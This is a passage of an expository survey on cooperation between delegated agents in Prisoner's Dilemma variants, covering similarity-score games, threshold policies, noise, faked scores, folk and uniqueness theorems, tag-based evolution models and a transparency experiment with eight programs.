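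where α is its sensitivity to its own parameter, β is its sensitivity to the other's, and h is the output of a small neural network with four hidden units. The network receives only θ₁², θ₂² and θ₁θ₂, all of which have zero slope when both parameters are zero. It can bend behaviour elsewhere, but it has no effect on the direction of learning at the midpoint. There, the ratio β/α takes the place of γ. If α is positive, players at the midpoint learn to cooperate more exactly when β/α is above γ*.

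Todorov and colleagues ran this version on the same four games, with five seeds per condition and 1,000 steps per run. When they held α, β and the network fixed, the results matched those of the simple formula with the same ratio. They then let the players learn α, β and the network's weights along with θ. Runs that started at α = 1 and β = 1.5, a ratio above the threshold in all four games, reached the same high total payoff as the runs with a fixed ratio of 1.5. Runs that started at α = β = 0 did not reliably get there. The summary of Todorov and colleagues for the 2026 ICML conference accordingly limits the claim about reaching cooperation to players that are "appropriately initialized". (Pretraining is another way to provide a favourable start.)

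The cold start is difficult because a small change in θ has almost no effect on anyone's behaviour when α and β are both zero. The players must first learn to respond to θ at all, and whether they have a reason to do so depends on whose payoff α and β are trained to increase. According to the paper's appendix, each player's learnable parameters include its own θ as well as α, β and the network weights, and each player updates them all to raise its own payoff rather than the joint payoff.

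The formula uses the same symbols α and β for both players, which leaves some doubt about whether each has its own copy. If so, player 1's β affects only player 1's behaviour, and the slope of its payoff in β is

−θ₂ × p₁(1 − p₁).

This is negative whenever θ₂ is positive, so a player whose opponent has a cooperative parameter gains by responding to it less. Player 1's responsiveness gives player 2 a reason to raise θ₂, but player 1's slope omits this benefit because it treats θ₂ as fixed.

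The cold-start failures fit the reading that each player has its own α and β. Starting from α = β = 0, each player would then update its parameters in whatever direction reduced its own cooperation. If the players shared one α and one β, each update would affect both of them. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the combined updates would raise cooperation from almost any starting point, so cold starts should have succeeded in that game.

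Separate copies also cast doubt on the warm-start result. Suppose, ignoring the small network, that two players with G = 3 start with θ near zero, α = 1 and β = 1.5. With the experiment's learning rates of 0.10 for θ and 0.005 for everything else, both players cooperate more than 99% of the time after 1,000 steps, and β has fallen only to about 1.45. By then all slopes are close to zero and learning has nearly stopped. If α and β changed as fast as θ, cooperation would climb to about 94% and then collapse into defection, as each player unlearned its response to the other. Cooperation may therefore have lasted in the experiment mainly because α and β changed so slowly.

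Other models do provide a reason to stay responsive. In Van Cleve and Akçay's work, a single inherited trait, such as the strength of an animal's concern for its partner, can determine both how much it helps and how strongly it responds, so selection cannot remove the response without changing the rest of the trait. In Guttman's *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), the reason comes from the order of events. Each actor first announces a rate at which it will match the other's contributions, and then both decide how much to give. A high matching rate benefits an actor because the other sees it and gives more. The model predicts that identical, perfectly informed actors will provide a public good efficiently without coercion. A gradient learner would find the same incentive only if its gradient included the effect of its own responsiveness on what the other player learns next.

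## Cooperation based on a single difference score

In Todorov and colleagues' model, a formula determines how the players respond to each other, and a principal who could submit a policy that ignored the other player would do so. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a game in which principals can submit such a policy but may have good reason not to. Each policy observes a single number measuring how different the two policies are. If one principal switches to a policy that defects more readily, the number goes up, and a policy that cooperates only at low numbers will then cooperate less.

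### The difference game

The difference game (the "diff meta game" of Oesterheld and colleagues) is built on a base game, here the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference game has four steps.

1. Each principal submits a policy, which is a function that takes one number and returns a probability of cooperating.
2. A fixed difference function takes the two policies and produces two difference scores, one for each policy. It may add random noise, so the two scores need not be equal.
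3. Each policy receives its own score, and nothing else, and chooses an action.
4. The principals receive the payoffs of the base game.

If the policies are π₁ and π₂ and they receive scores d₁ and d₂, player 1's payoff is

(1 − π₁(d₁)) + G × π₂(d₂),

averaged over the noise. This is the same formula as before, but now both terms depend on both policies, because each score does.

The definition doesn't restrict what the score measures. A real number has infinitely many digits, so in principle a score could encode the opponent's whole program, which would restore full transparency. Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in scores that measure difference in the ordinary sense. The possible outcomes depend on how one defines that sense, which a later section discusses.

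The score also has to measure the right kind of difference. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said that the policies need information about how similarly they approach the game they are playing. Whether two players have the same hair colour is irrelevant. General similarity probably isn't enough either, since two programs could share 99% of their code and differ in the 1% that decides whether to cooperate.

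*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggests that the score could come from a mediator who wants to help the players cooperate, or from something less formal, such as agents seeing that the same code base produced them both. This mediator has less power than the word usually implies in game theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes mediation as delegating decisions to a third party, but in the difference game the mediator only reports a number and each policy still makes its own choice. The mediator does need access to both policies, or at least some way to test them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out that the 2023 paper takes the construction of the score as given, and it tries two constructions for language models. One applies a fixed formula, usually the share of benchmark questions on which two models give the same answer.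 In the other, a model looks at the other model's answers, reasoning or both and judges how similar the two models are. By Oesterheld's standard, either score is useful only as far as it predicts similar play in the dilemma.

### Two policies with different thresholds

A threshold policy takes one action when the score is at or below a set value and another action when it is above. In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, every policy cooperates at or below its threshold and defects above it, so a principal's whole choice comes down to one number, θ. (The reverse policy, which cooperates only with dissimilar opponents, would reward a principal for being different and defecting.) The score that player i receives is

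|θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is noise drawn separately for each player, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose player 1 submits a threshold of 1/2 and player 2 submits 3/4. The gap is 1/4, so each score is 1/4 plus noise. Player 1 cooperates if 1/4 + Z₁ is at most 1/2, so Z₁ must be at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time. Player 2 cooperates if Z₂ is at most 1/2, which happens 50% of the time. With G = 3, player 1 gets 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.25 and player 2 gets 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25.

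Player 2 would do better by lowering its threshold to 1/2. The gap then disappears, both players cooperate 50% of the time, and each gets 2. Player 2 cooperates as often as before, because its threshold and its score both fall by 1/4. Player 1 cooperates more, because its score also falls while its threshold stays the same. The same argument works for any two thresholds, so a player never has a reason to submit a higher threshold than its opponent's.

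### When full cooperation is an equilibrium

If both principals submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. The table lists what happens when one principal submits a different threshold and the other stays at 1.

| Own threshold | Own cooperation | Other's cooperation | Payoff, G = 3 | Payoff, G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.70 | 1.35 |
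| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 | 1.55 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 70% | 2.70 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| 0 or less | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When G = 3, moving from 1 to 0.9 lowers the deviating principal's payoff from 3 to 2.9, and every other deviation in the table is at least as bad. When G = 1.5, the same move raises the payoff from 1.5 to 1.55, and moving to 0.5 raises it even more.

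To find where the change happens, suppose both thresholds are at some value t between 0 and 1, and player 1 lowers its own by a small amount Δ. Both scores rise by Δ. Player 2 now cooperates only if Z₂ is at most t − Δ, so it cooperates Δ less often. Player 1's score has risen by Δ and its threshold has fallen by Δ, so it cooperates only if Z₁ is at most t − 2Δ, which is 2Δ less often. Player 1 therefore gains 2Δ from its own defection and loses GΔ from player 2's. The change in its payoff is

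(2 − G) × Δ,

and the move doesn't pay as long as G is at least 2. In the terms of the first section, the opposing policy reacts half as strongly as the deviator changes, so r = 1/2, and the condition that r be at least 1/G gives the same answer.

Larger reductions don't change this. Once its threshold has fallen to t/2, player 1 always defects and gains nothing by lowering it further, while player 2 cooperates less and less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, for the reason given above. So for G of at least 2, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium. If G is greater than 2, the equilibrium is strict, meaning that every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff.

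Proposition 1 of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* adds that the only other equilibria are those in which both thresholds are 0 or below, so both players always defect. Two different positive thresholds can't be an equilibrium because the player with the higher one would lower it. Two thresholds above 1 can't be an equilibrium either. If both were 1.2, one principal could lower theirs to 1 and defect 20% of the time without raising the other's score above 1.2, for an expected payoff of 3.2 when G = 3.

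That still leaves a great many equilibria, but choosing among them is easier than in the program game. In each one, both players get the same payoff, 1 + (G − 1)t at a shared threshold t, so both principals prefer t = 1 and have no conflict like the one over the 40% deal. They can still get stuck at a lower threshold. If both are at 0.5 with G = 3, each gets 2, and a principal who moves up alone to 0.6 gets only 1.7.

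When G is below 2, the example has no cooperative equilibrium. The best response to any threshold between 0 and 1 is half that threshold. If the principals take turns best-responding, the thresholds go from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and cooperation soon disappears.

### How strongly the score has to react

The number 2 comes from this particular score and isn't a general limit on cooperation. Suppose the score multiplies the gap by k before the noise comes in. If player 1 lowers its threshold by Δ from a shared value, both scores rise by kΔ. Player 2 cooperates kΔ less often and player 1 (k + 1)Δ less often, so the move fails to pay when Gk is at least k + 1, or

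G ≥ 1 + 1/k.

For k = 1, this is the earlier condition. Cooperation is stable from G = 1.5 if k = 2, and from G = 3 if k = 1/2. With a very sensitive score (large k), it is stable at almost any G above 1.

The score must also change in proportion to small differences. A squared gap barely changes when a principal makes a small departure. If both thresholds are 1 and one principal moves to 0.9, the squared gap is only 0.01. The deviator then cooperates 89% of the time and the other player 99%, so with G = 3 the deviator gets 0.11 + 2.97 = 3.08, more than the 3 from full cooperation. Full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, and raising G doesn't restore it, because a small enough deviation always raises the deviator's payoff. The absolute gap avoids this problem because it has a sharp corner at zero, so even a tiny departure from the opponent's threshold brings a proportionate penalty.

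### How simple learners would move their thresholds

That corner matters for learning too, and it makes the order in which the players learn surprisingly important.

When G is above 2, alternating best-response training with exact best responses finds cooperation immediately. The unique best response to a threshold between 0 and 1 is to copy it, and once the first player has done so, neither player can gain by changing. If player 1 starts at 0.5 and player 2 at 0.75, both end up at 0.75 when player 1 moves first and at 0.5 when player 2 does. The result therefore depends on the starting thresholds and on who moves first, and further training does not raise the thresholds towards 1.

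Two naive gradient learners that update at the same time do much worse. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and G = 3, the slope of the lower player's payoff is G − 2 = +1 and the slope of the higher player's is −G = −3. At a step size of 0.01, the lower threshold rises by 0.01 per step and the higher one falls by 0.03. After six steps they are at 0.56 and 0.57. On the seventh they cross, to 0.57 and 0.54, so the player that started lower is now the higher one. The thresholds keep crossing after that, and both fall over time because the higher one always drops faster than the lower one rises. Their average falls by 0.01 per step, and after about 60 steps almost no cooperation is left.

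A larger G doesn't help, because the two slopes always average −1, the same as in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. A smaller step size only slows the decline. Starting from identical thresholds doesn't help either, because the usual software sets the slope of an absolute value to zero at its corner. The gradient then leaves out the effect of each learner's own move on the score and includes only the gain from defecting.

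This is a failure of the learning rule, since mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium for these payoffs. Each learner responds correctly to the other player's position before the step, but both move, so they never settle on a shared value. Freezing one player while the other learns removes the problem.

Neither scheme does well when it starts from defection. If both thresholds are below 0, a small change in either doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, so the slopes are zero. A gradient learner with a negative threshold is also stuck when its opponent's threshold is 0.6, although jumping to 0.6 would raise its payoff from 1 to 2.2. These learners still have an easier task than a neural network, because every policy available to them already has the right form. A neural network would first have to learn to treat low and high scores differently, which is why the networks of Oesterheld and colleagues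 needed pretraining.

### Noise

Noise in the score can help cooperation in the threshold example. Without noise, both players could submit a threshold of 1 and cooperate, but either could then gain by switching to 0.4. The gap would be 0.6, which is above 0.4 and below 1, so the player who switched would defect while the other still cooperated. A similar switch works against any positive threshold. Cooperation is therefore stable only when both thresholds are exactly 0, where each policy cooperates only if the other has exactly the same threshold. This is the exact-match program again, and it is just as hard to learn. Noise makes the response gradual, so a player who is slightly less cooperative meets slightly less cooperation.

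The amount of noise makes no difference, as long as there is some. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of noise that runs from 0 to 100,000 instead of from 0 to 1. If both principals then submit thresholds of 100,000, both policies always cooperate, and a principal who drops to 90,000 gets the same payoff as one who dropped from 1 to 0.9 under the original noise. In general, multiplying the noise and both thresholds by the same factor scales both sides of every comparison between score and threshold equally, so every cooperation probability stays the same.

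This result depends on the principals being able to use thresholds and gaps as large as the noise. Many real measures of difference don't allow that. For example, the share of test questions on which two models disagree can't exceed 100%. Suppose thresholds can't go above 1 and the noise runs from 0 to 10. Two policies with thresholds of 1 would then cooperate only 10% of the time, and with G = 3 each principal would get 1.2. So the result is better read as a fact about this model than as a reason to tolerate noisy scores in practice.

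The shape of the noise matters more. Proposition 2 of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* applies when G = 2, the noise has a single peak (as in a normal distribution), and every range of values has some chance of occurring. The two principals then have to submit the same threshold, and it can't be above the peak.

Whether a player gains by lowering its threshold depends on the shape of the noise distribution just below that threshold. Suppose both thresholds are θ and player 1 lowers its own by Δ. Player 2 stops cooperating when its noise falls between θ − Δ and θ, and player 1 stops cooperating when its noise falls in a range twice as wide, from θ − 2Δ to θ. With G = 2, player 1 breaks even if its own cooperation falls by twice as much as player 2's. It therefore gains if the lower half of its range, from θ − 2Δ to θ − Δ, is more probable than the upper half. If θ is at or below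 the peak, the distribution rises up to θ, so the upper half is at least as probable and player 1 does not gain. If θ is above the peak, the distribution is decreasing in the range just below θ, so player 1 gains from a small enough reduction.

For normal noise, half of all values lie below the peak, so in any equilibrium both players defect at least half the time. Each player therefore gets at most 1.5, compared with 2 under full cooperation. This limit holds however small the noise is, which surprised Filan. It follows from scale invariance, since shrinking the noise only shrinks the thresholds.

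But G = 2 is a borderline case, where a small reduction in a player's threshold exactly breaks even under uniform noise, so any downward slope in the distribution makes it beneficial. For G = 3, checking the same inequality numerically shows that much more cooperation is possible. With normal noise, both thresholds can be as high as 1.7 standard deviations above the peak, where each player cooperates about 95% of the time and gets about 2.9. The maximum cooperation rate approaches 100% as G grows.

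Cooperation never reaches 100%, whatever the payoffs, because normal noise is unbounded and will sometimes push the score above any finite threshold. An agent can always cooperate only by ignoring the score, and the best response to such an agent is to always defect. For large G, however, the loss is small.

### Faked scores

So far, each score has been an honest measurement with noise added. But a principal would like its policy to look like a copy of the opponent while defecting. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cautions against relying on scores that agents can't verify, because others could fabricate them to manipulate deployed agents.

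Oesterheld and colleagues add faking to the uniform-noise example. Each player can try to make the other see a score of exactly 0. The attempt fails with probability p, in which case the other player sees the usual score and never learns of the attempt. There is no penalty for trying, so both players always try.

If both thresholds are 1, faking changes nothing, because both policies cooperate anyway and each principal gets G. Now suppose player 1 submits a negative threshold, so that it always defects, even when it sees a 0. Its fakes still succeed with probability 1 − p, and player 2 cooperates each time they do. When they fail, player 2 sees a score above its threshold and defects. Player 1 therefore gets

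1 + G × (1 − p).

Full cooperation is stable against this deviation only if G is at least as large, which simplifies to

Gp ≥ 1.

With G = 3, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the policies see the true score with probability p of at least 1/3. At p = 0.5, a defector gets 2.5 and would do better by cooperating. At p = 0.2, it gets 3.4, which is more than it would get by cooperating. The required probability falls as G grows, and with G = 10 full cooperation is still an equilibrium even if faking the score succeeds nine times in ten.

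The earlier condition that G be at least 2 still applies. If player 1 lowers its threshold only a little, the change matters only when the fakes fail, so p multiplies both the gain and the loss and cancels out. The new condition comes entirely from the jump to a negative threshold. In the appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Proposition 15 gives this condition as Gp ≥ 0. That can't be right, because it is true for every p, including p = 0, where every score is a fake 0 that carries no information and defection is the best response to everything.

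The proposition also treats all shared thresholds between 0 and 1 alike, but lower ones are more fragile. Two players at a shared threshold t cooperate with probability 1 − p + pt. Comparing their payoff with that of the permanent defector gives the condition

t ≥ (1 − p)/(p(G − 1)).

With G = 3 and p = 0.5, only shared thresholds of at least 0.5 are equilibria. At p = 1/3, only full cooperation remains an equilibrium. This is because a pair that cooperates less has less to lose, while the defector's fakes are worth just as much.

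If the two players differ in how often they see the truth, each player's incentive to cooperate depends on how often the other sees it. Being hard to fool therefore protects a player, and opponents will defect against a player who is easily fooled even if that player's own fakes rarely work.

A gradient learner might not learn that faking has made defection profitable. Suppose G = 3, p = 0.2 and both thresholds start at 1. As player 1 lowers its threshold, its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9 at a threshold of 0.5 and to 2.6 just above 0, then rises to 3.4 below 0. A learner that follows the local slope while its opponent's threshold stays fixed would therefore stay at 1. A principal who could work out the payoffs, or who simply tried a policy that always defects, would switch to defection.

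## How much the agents must see for cooperation to hold

In the threshold example, cooperation depended on how steeply the score rose with the gap, on the shape of the noise and on how often players could fake a score. Those conditions are specific to that kind of score. If any score is allowed, a single well-chosen bit can support every outcome that full transparency supports. But even a lot of information about an opponent can give a policy no basis for cooperating if the opponent's principal can change how the opponent acts without changing what others see.

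### One bit can be enough

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves a folk theorem for difference games that matches the one for program games. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it can guarantee itself, some difference score lets two policies produce that outcome in equilibrium. No score makes any other outcome possible in equilibrium, because a principal can always submit a policy that ignores the score. A noiseless score that takes only the values 0 and 1 and gives both policies the same value is enough.

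The unequal deal from the program game illustrates how one bit can be enough. In this example, player 1 always cooperates, player 2 cooperates 40% of the time, and G = 3. The construction has three parts.

1. Policy A, for player 1, cooperates if the score is 0 and defects if it is 1.
2. Policy B, for player 2, cooperates with probability 40% if the score is 0 and defects if it is 1.
3. The score is 0 if player 1 submits A and player 2 submits B. Otherwise it is 1.

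If both principals submit these policies, they get 1.2 and 3.6. If either submits anything else, the other's policy sees a 1 and defects, so the principal who switched gets a payoff of at most 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. The same construction works for any deal the theorem allows. In games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the policies respond to a 1 with whatever action holds the opponent down to its guaranteed payoff.

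The theorem shows that a suitable score exists for each outcome, but different outcomes generally need different scores. The designer of the score therefore has to settle on the deal beforehand, down to the 40%, and build a score that identifies the two policies that carry it out. In the program game, the principals write the deal into their programs, whereas here the designer writes it into the score and so has to choose among the equilibria.

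This score also doesn't measure difference in any ordinary sense, because A and B act differently but receive a 0, while two identical policies receive a 1 if both principals submit A. It is no easier to learn from than the exact-match program, because the slightest change to either policy turns the 0 into a 1.

### Scores that treat copies as alike

Cooperation based on similarity should lead players to behave similarly, at least when they are in the same position. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for threshold policies. Their uniqueness theorem requires two assumptions about the base game and three about the score.

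- The game is symmetric. Both players have the same actions, and swapping the players swaps their payoffs.
- Payoffs split into a part from each player, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. My action adds a fixed amount to my payoff and a fixed amount to yours, whatever you do.
- The score is symmetric. It makes no difference which player submits which policy, or which of the two receives which score.
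- Copies look most alike. A policy is at least as likely to see a low score against an exact copy as against any other policy.
- High scores are uninformative. A principal can make its policy look as different from the opponent's as possible and still have it play any action it likes. If only cooperators could look very different, for example, a high score would be a sign of cooperation, and the assumption would fail.

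The theorem concerns the best equilibria, those where no other equilibrium gives one player more without giving the other less. Under the five assumptions, both players get the same payoff in any such equilibrium. All the best equilibria, if any exist, must therefore have the same payoffs, because one with a higher payoff would be better for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal payoffs also mean that both players cooperate equally often.

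In the proof, the poorer principal copies the richer one's agent. Suppose a score meets the assumptions and the principals have reached the 40% deal. Principal 1 gets 1.2, but it could submit a copy of B. Two copies of B look at least as alike as A and B did, so both still see a low score and cooperate 40% of the time. Each principal then gets 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. Principal 1 gains by switching, so the deal is not an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium in the folk theorem only because the score used there treats two copies of B as different.

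In an unequal outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the richer player cooperates less, so the poorer player can gain by copying the richer player's policy. The poorer player then defects as often as the richer one did, and the richer player's policy cooperates at least as much as before because it now faces a copy. This requires the richer player's policy to be at least as cooperative at low scores (more similar policies) as at high ones. If it rewarded dissimilarity instead, the poorer player could make its policy as different as possible and always defect, so the original pair would not have been an equilibrium.

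For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out every unequal equilibrium in threshold policies, not just the best ones. In other games, one player may get a lower payoff only because it gives the other more while keeping no less for itself. The player with the higher payoff can then copy the other's policy without losing anything. This leads to another equilibrium that is better for the player who had the lower payoff and no worse for the other. The general theorem therefore has to be restricted to the best equilibria.

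The symmetry assumption excludes some odd cases. Suppose the score is 0 for exact copies and 1 otherwise, except that player 2 mistakenly sees a high score 10% of the time when it faces a copy. If both principals submit the exact-match policy with G = 3, player 2 defects 10% of the time and player 1 never does. Player 1 gets 2.7 and player 2 gets 3.1, so the player with the worse information does better. This is still an equilibrium because a principal who submits anything else gets at most 1.

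The case where payoffs don't split matters more in practice, because it covers most real interactions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma that contains a game of Chicken. Each player can defect, or cooperate in one of two ways, which we call daring and swerving. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Defect | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
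| Defect | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Dare | −5, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Swerve | −5, 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both agents see a score that is 0 if neither policy would ever defect on seeing a 0, and 1 otherwise. Principal 1's policy dares at 0, principal 2's swerves at 0, and both defect at 1, so the principals get 3 and 1. If either principal switches to a policy that defects at 0, both agents see a 1 and defect, and both principals get 0. Principal 1's payoff drops from 3 to 1 if it switches to swerving at 0, and principal 2's drops from 1 to 0 if it switches to daring at 0.

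So this is an equilibrium, and so is its mirror image, in which principal 2 gets the 3. Neither is better for both players. Copying the player with the higher payoff doesn't help, because if both policies dare, both players get nothing. The score solves the problem of defection, but the players still have conflicting interests over who swerves.

The theorem does not guarantee any minimum level of cooperation. For example, a score that is always 0 meets all three assumptions about scores. Every policy then acts as though it had no information, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's payoff is 1, which satisfies the theorem's guarantee that payoffs are unique and equal.

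### When information is worthless

A constant score is worthless for an obvious reason. The first section mentioned a less obvious case, in the model where each policy receives a belief about which policy the opponent's principal submitted. There, information is worthless if both players have what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for every policy it might submit, every belief that policy might receive, and every action, there is a second policy that

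- produces the same belief in the opponent as the first one, and
- plays the chosen action on receiving that belief.

When both players have them, only the base game's pure equilibria survive. Suppose two policies form an equilibrium in which player 1 plays a₁ and player 2 plays a₂. Let x be player 1's best response to a₂ in the base game. Principal 1 can replace its policy with one that looks the same to player 2 and plays x. Player 2's policy receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂, and principal 1 gets the highest payoff possible against a₂. Because the original policies were an equilibrium, this payoff can't be higher than the one from a₁, so a₁ is also a best response to a₂. By the same argument, a₂ is a best response to a₁, so the two actions form an equilibrium of the base game. The base game's pure equilibria survive whatever information the agents have, for the reason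 the first section gave for mutual defection.

The first half of the argument uses only one player's deviations, and these are enough to rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 has undetectable deviations, it defects in every pure equilibrium. Player 2 would then get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by always defecting, so it defects too, even if its own policy is fully visible to player 1.

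Duclaux and colleagues also derive a counting test. Policies that look the same to the opponent form a group, and if a player has undetectable deviations, each group must contain at least one policy for every action. With eight policies and two actions, this allows at most four groups, so an opponent who can distinguish five or more groups will detect at least some deviations.

Detecting deviations is necessary for cooperation here but not sufficient. In the threshold example with G = 1.5, every change of threshold changes the score, but full cooperation still fails because the opponent's response is too weak to cancel the gain from defecting. The theorem also applies to difference scores if we require the substitute to leave the opponent's score unchanged and to play the chosen action whatever score it receives.

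### Tags

An arbitrary label is the clearest case of undetectable deviations. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which each principal submits a policy and a tag, a number from 1 to 100. Each policy sees the opponent's tag and then chooses an action. For example, a principal could submit tag 7 and a policy that cooperates only with tag 7.

If both principals do this, both policies cooperate. But either principal could keep the tag and switch to a policy that always defects. The opponent would still see a 7 and cooperate, so the principal who switched would gain 1. An equilibrium also can't include a policy that cooperates with some tag the opponent doesn't currently have, because the opponent's principal would adopt that tag and defect. So in every equilibrium, both policies defect against every tag. Game theorists call such tags cheap talk, meaning messages that neither lower the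 sender's payoff nor commit the sender to anything.

Given that result, tags produce a surprising amount of cooperation in simulated evolution. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents, each with a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent met three others at random and donated to those whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation cost the donor 0.1 and gave the recipient 1, which corresponds to G = 10. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, which inherited their parent's tag and tolerance, with occasional mutations. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6% of encounters.

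The cooperation was never stable. A group whose members had nearly identical tags and helped one another would grow to 75–80% of the population. Then a mutant would appear with a similar tag and a lower tolerance. It received help from the group and gave little back, so its descendants took over. Those descendants shared a tag and donated to one another, until a still less tolerant mutant repeated the process. Donation rates dropped during each takeover and recovered afterwards.

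These results depended heavily on the settings. With two encounters per generation instead of three, the donation rate was 4.3%. With three encounters, it stayed near 73.5% up to a cost of 0.3, then fell to 24.7% at 0.5 (G = 2) and 2.2% at 0.6.

The model also gave agents no way to always defect, the option that matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tolerance could not go below zero, so two agents with the same tag always had to donate to each other. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, reran the simulation with slightly negative tolerances, which let agents refuse everyone, and the average donation rate fell to 1.48%.

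In their reply, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reproduced this collapse but attributed much of it to how often mutation created agents that never donate. They found that cooperation could emerge when the bias towards such mutants was weaker, though how much depended on many other settings. They accepted that defectors can invade any tag group, but argued that a population can still cooperate much of the time if new cooperative groups form as quickly as old ones collapse. In *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation*, Traulsen and Schuster (2003) reproduced the rise and fall of cooperative groups in a simpler version of the model when mutation produced a net drift towards more cooperation.

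Later models let agents defect from the start and reach a similar conclusion. Traulsen (2008), in *Mechanisms for similarity based cooperation*, found that defectors who adopt a group's signal can bring down cooperation within it, but derived conditions under which cooperators still make up more than half of a finite population on average. Kroumi (2026), in *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, considered cooperators who help less often as the distance between tags grows. Selection favours these cooperators at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio when they discriminate more sharply, and helping only exact matches works best. Selection favours them much less when tags rarely mutate, presumably because defectors then keep the same tag as the cooperators they exploit.

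Tags work in these models because offspring inherit a tag and a behaviour together. For a while after a new group forms, its tag predicts how its members will act. Mutation gradually breaks this link, and a principal who can choose the tag and the policy separately breaks it at once. So the simulations, which describe populations that never settle into an equilibrium, don't contradict the cheap-talk result. They also give little reason to expect cooperation between two principals who each pick a policy for a single game.

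### An experiment with eight programs

Theory gives little guidance on how much cooperation to expect when agents' information about each other is useful but incomplete. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always supports more cooperation, a question they studied experimentally in a small Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Each payoff is 1 less than the corresponding G = 3 payoff used here, so the incentives are identical.

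Each principal could choose among eight programs.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | The opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | The opponent would defect against DefectBot |
| OBot | The opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | The opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that simulates and copies its opponent |
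| DupocBot | It finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | It finds no proof that the opponent will defect against it |

DupocBot is the proof-searching program from the section on full transparency. TitForTatBot has no history to respond to, so it simulates what the opponent would do against an unconditional cooperator.

Under partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each of the eight possible opponents. It works out which of them it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain, and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, the caution parameter. At a caution of 0.8, for example, the total must be at least 80%.

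The beliefs give more probability to programs close to the true opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured closeness in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits that turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the code's length. A temperature setting controls how tightly the belief concentrates on the true program. To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues computed a transparency level, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. Eight equally likely programs leave 3 bits of uncertainty, so at a level of 50% the information removes 1.5 bits on average.

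They varied transparency in steps of one percentage point and enumerated the equilibria at each step. To see which of several equilibria a population tends to reach, they also ran replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

At full transparency, the programs always cooperated with each other in some equilibria, always defected in others, and both cooperated 61% of the time in a single remaining equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 populations from random mixtures of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. It was also the only program in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each player chose it with a probability of at least 1/9. The unconditional cooperators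 did well only because DupocBot kept the defectors out.

Partial transparency produced a sharp threshold at each level of caution. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

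Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the transparency threshold, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium there. No population reached full cooperation below the threshold. For example, with the behavioural measure and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 47% transparency, while all populations cooperated fully at 48%.

Jumps like this are to be expected with so few programs. A program's action changes only when its total crosses the caution level, so a small increase in transparency usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one. In the last row of the table, caution is 1, so a program must be certain before it cooperates. Without full transparency, it always assigns some probability to facing DefectBot. DupocBot would not cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with nobody.

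The exceptions below the threshold all occurred with the behavioural measure. At 3% transparency with a caution of 0.7, at 13–15% with 0.8, and at 34–37% with 0.9, partly cooperative equilibria existed and the populations never settled. They cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, with both sides cooperating in about 20% of encounters on average. At somewhat higher transparency, the cycles stopped and defection took over again, so more transparency did not always mean more cooperation, even in this small example.

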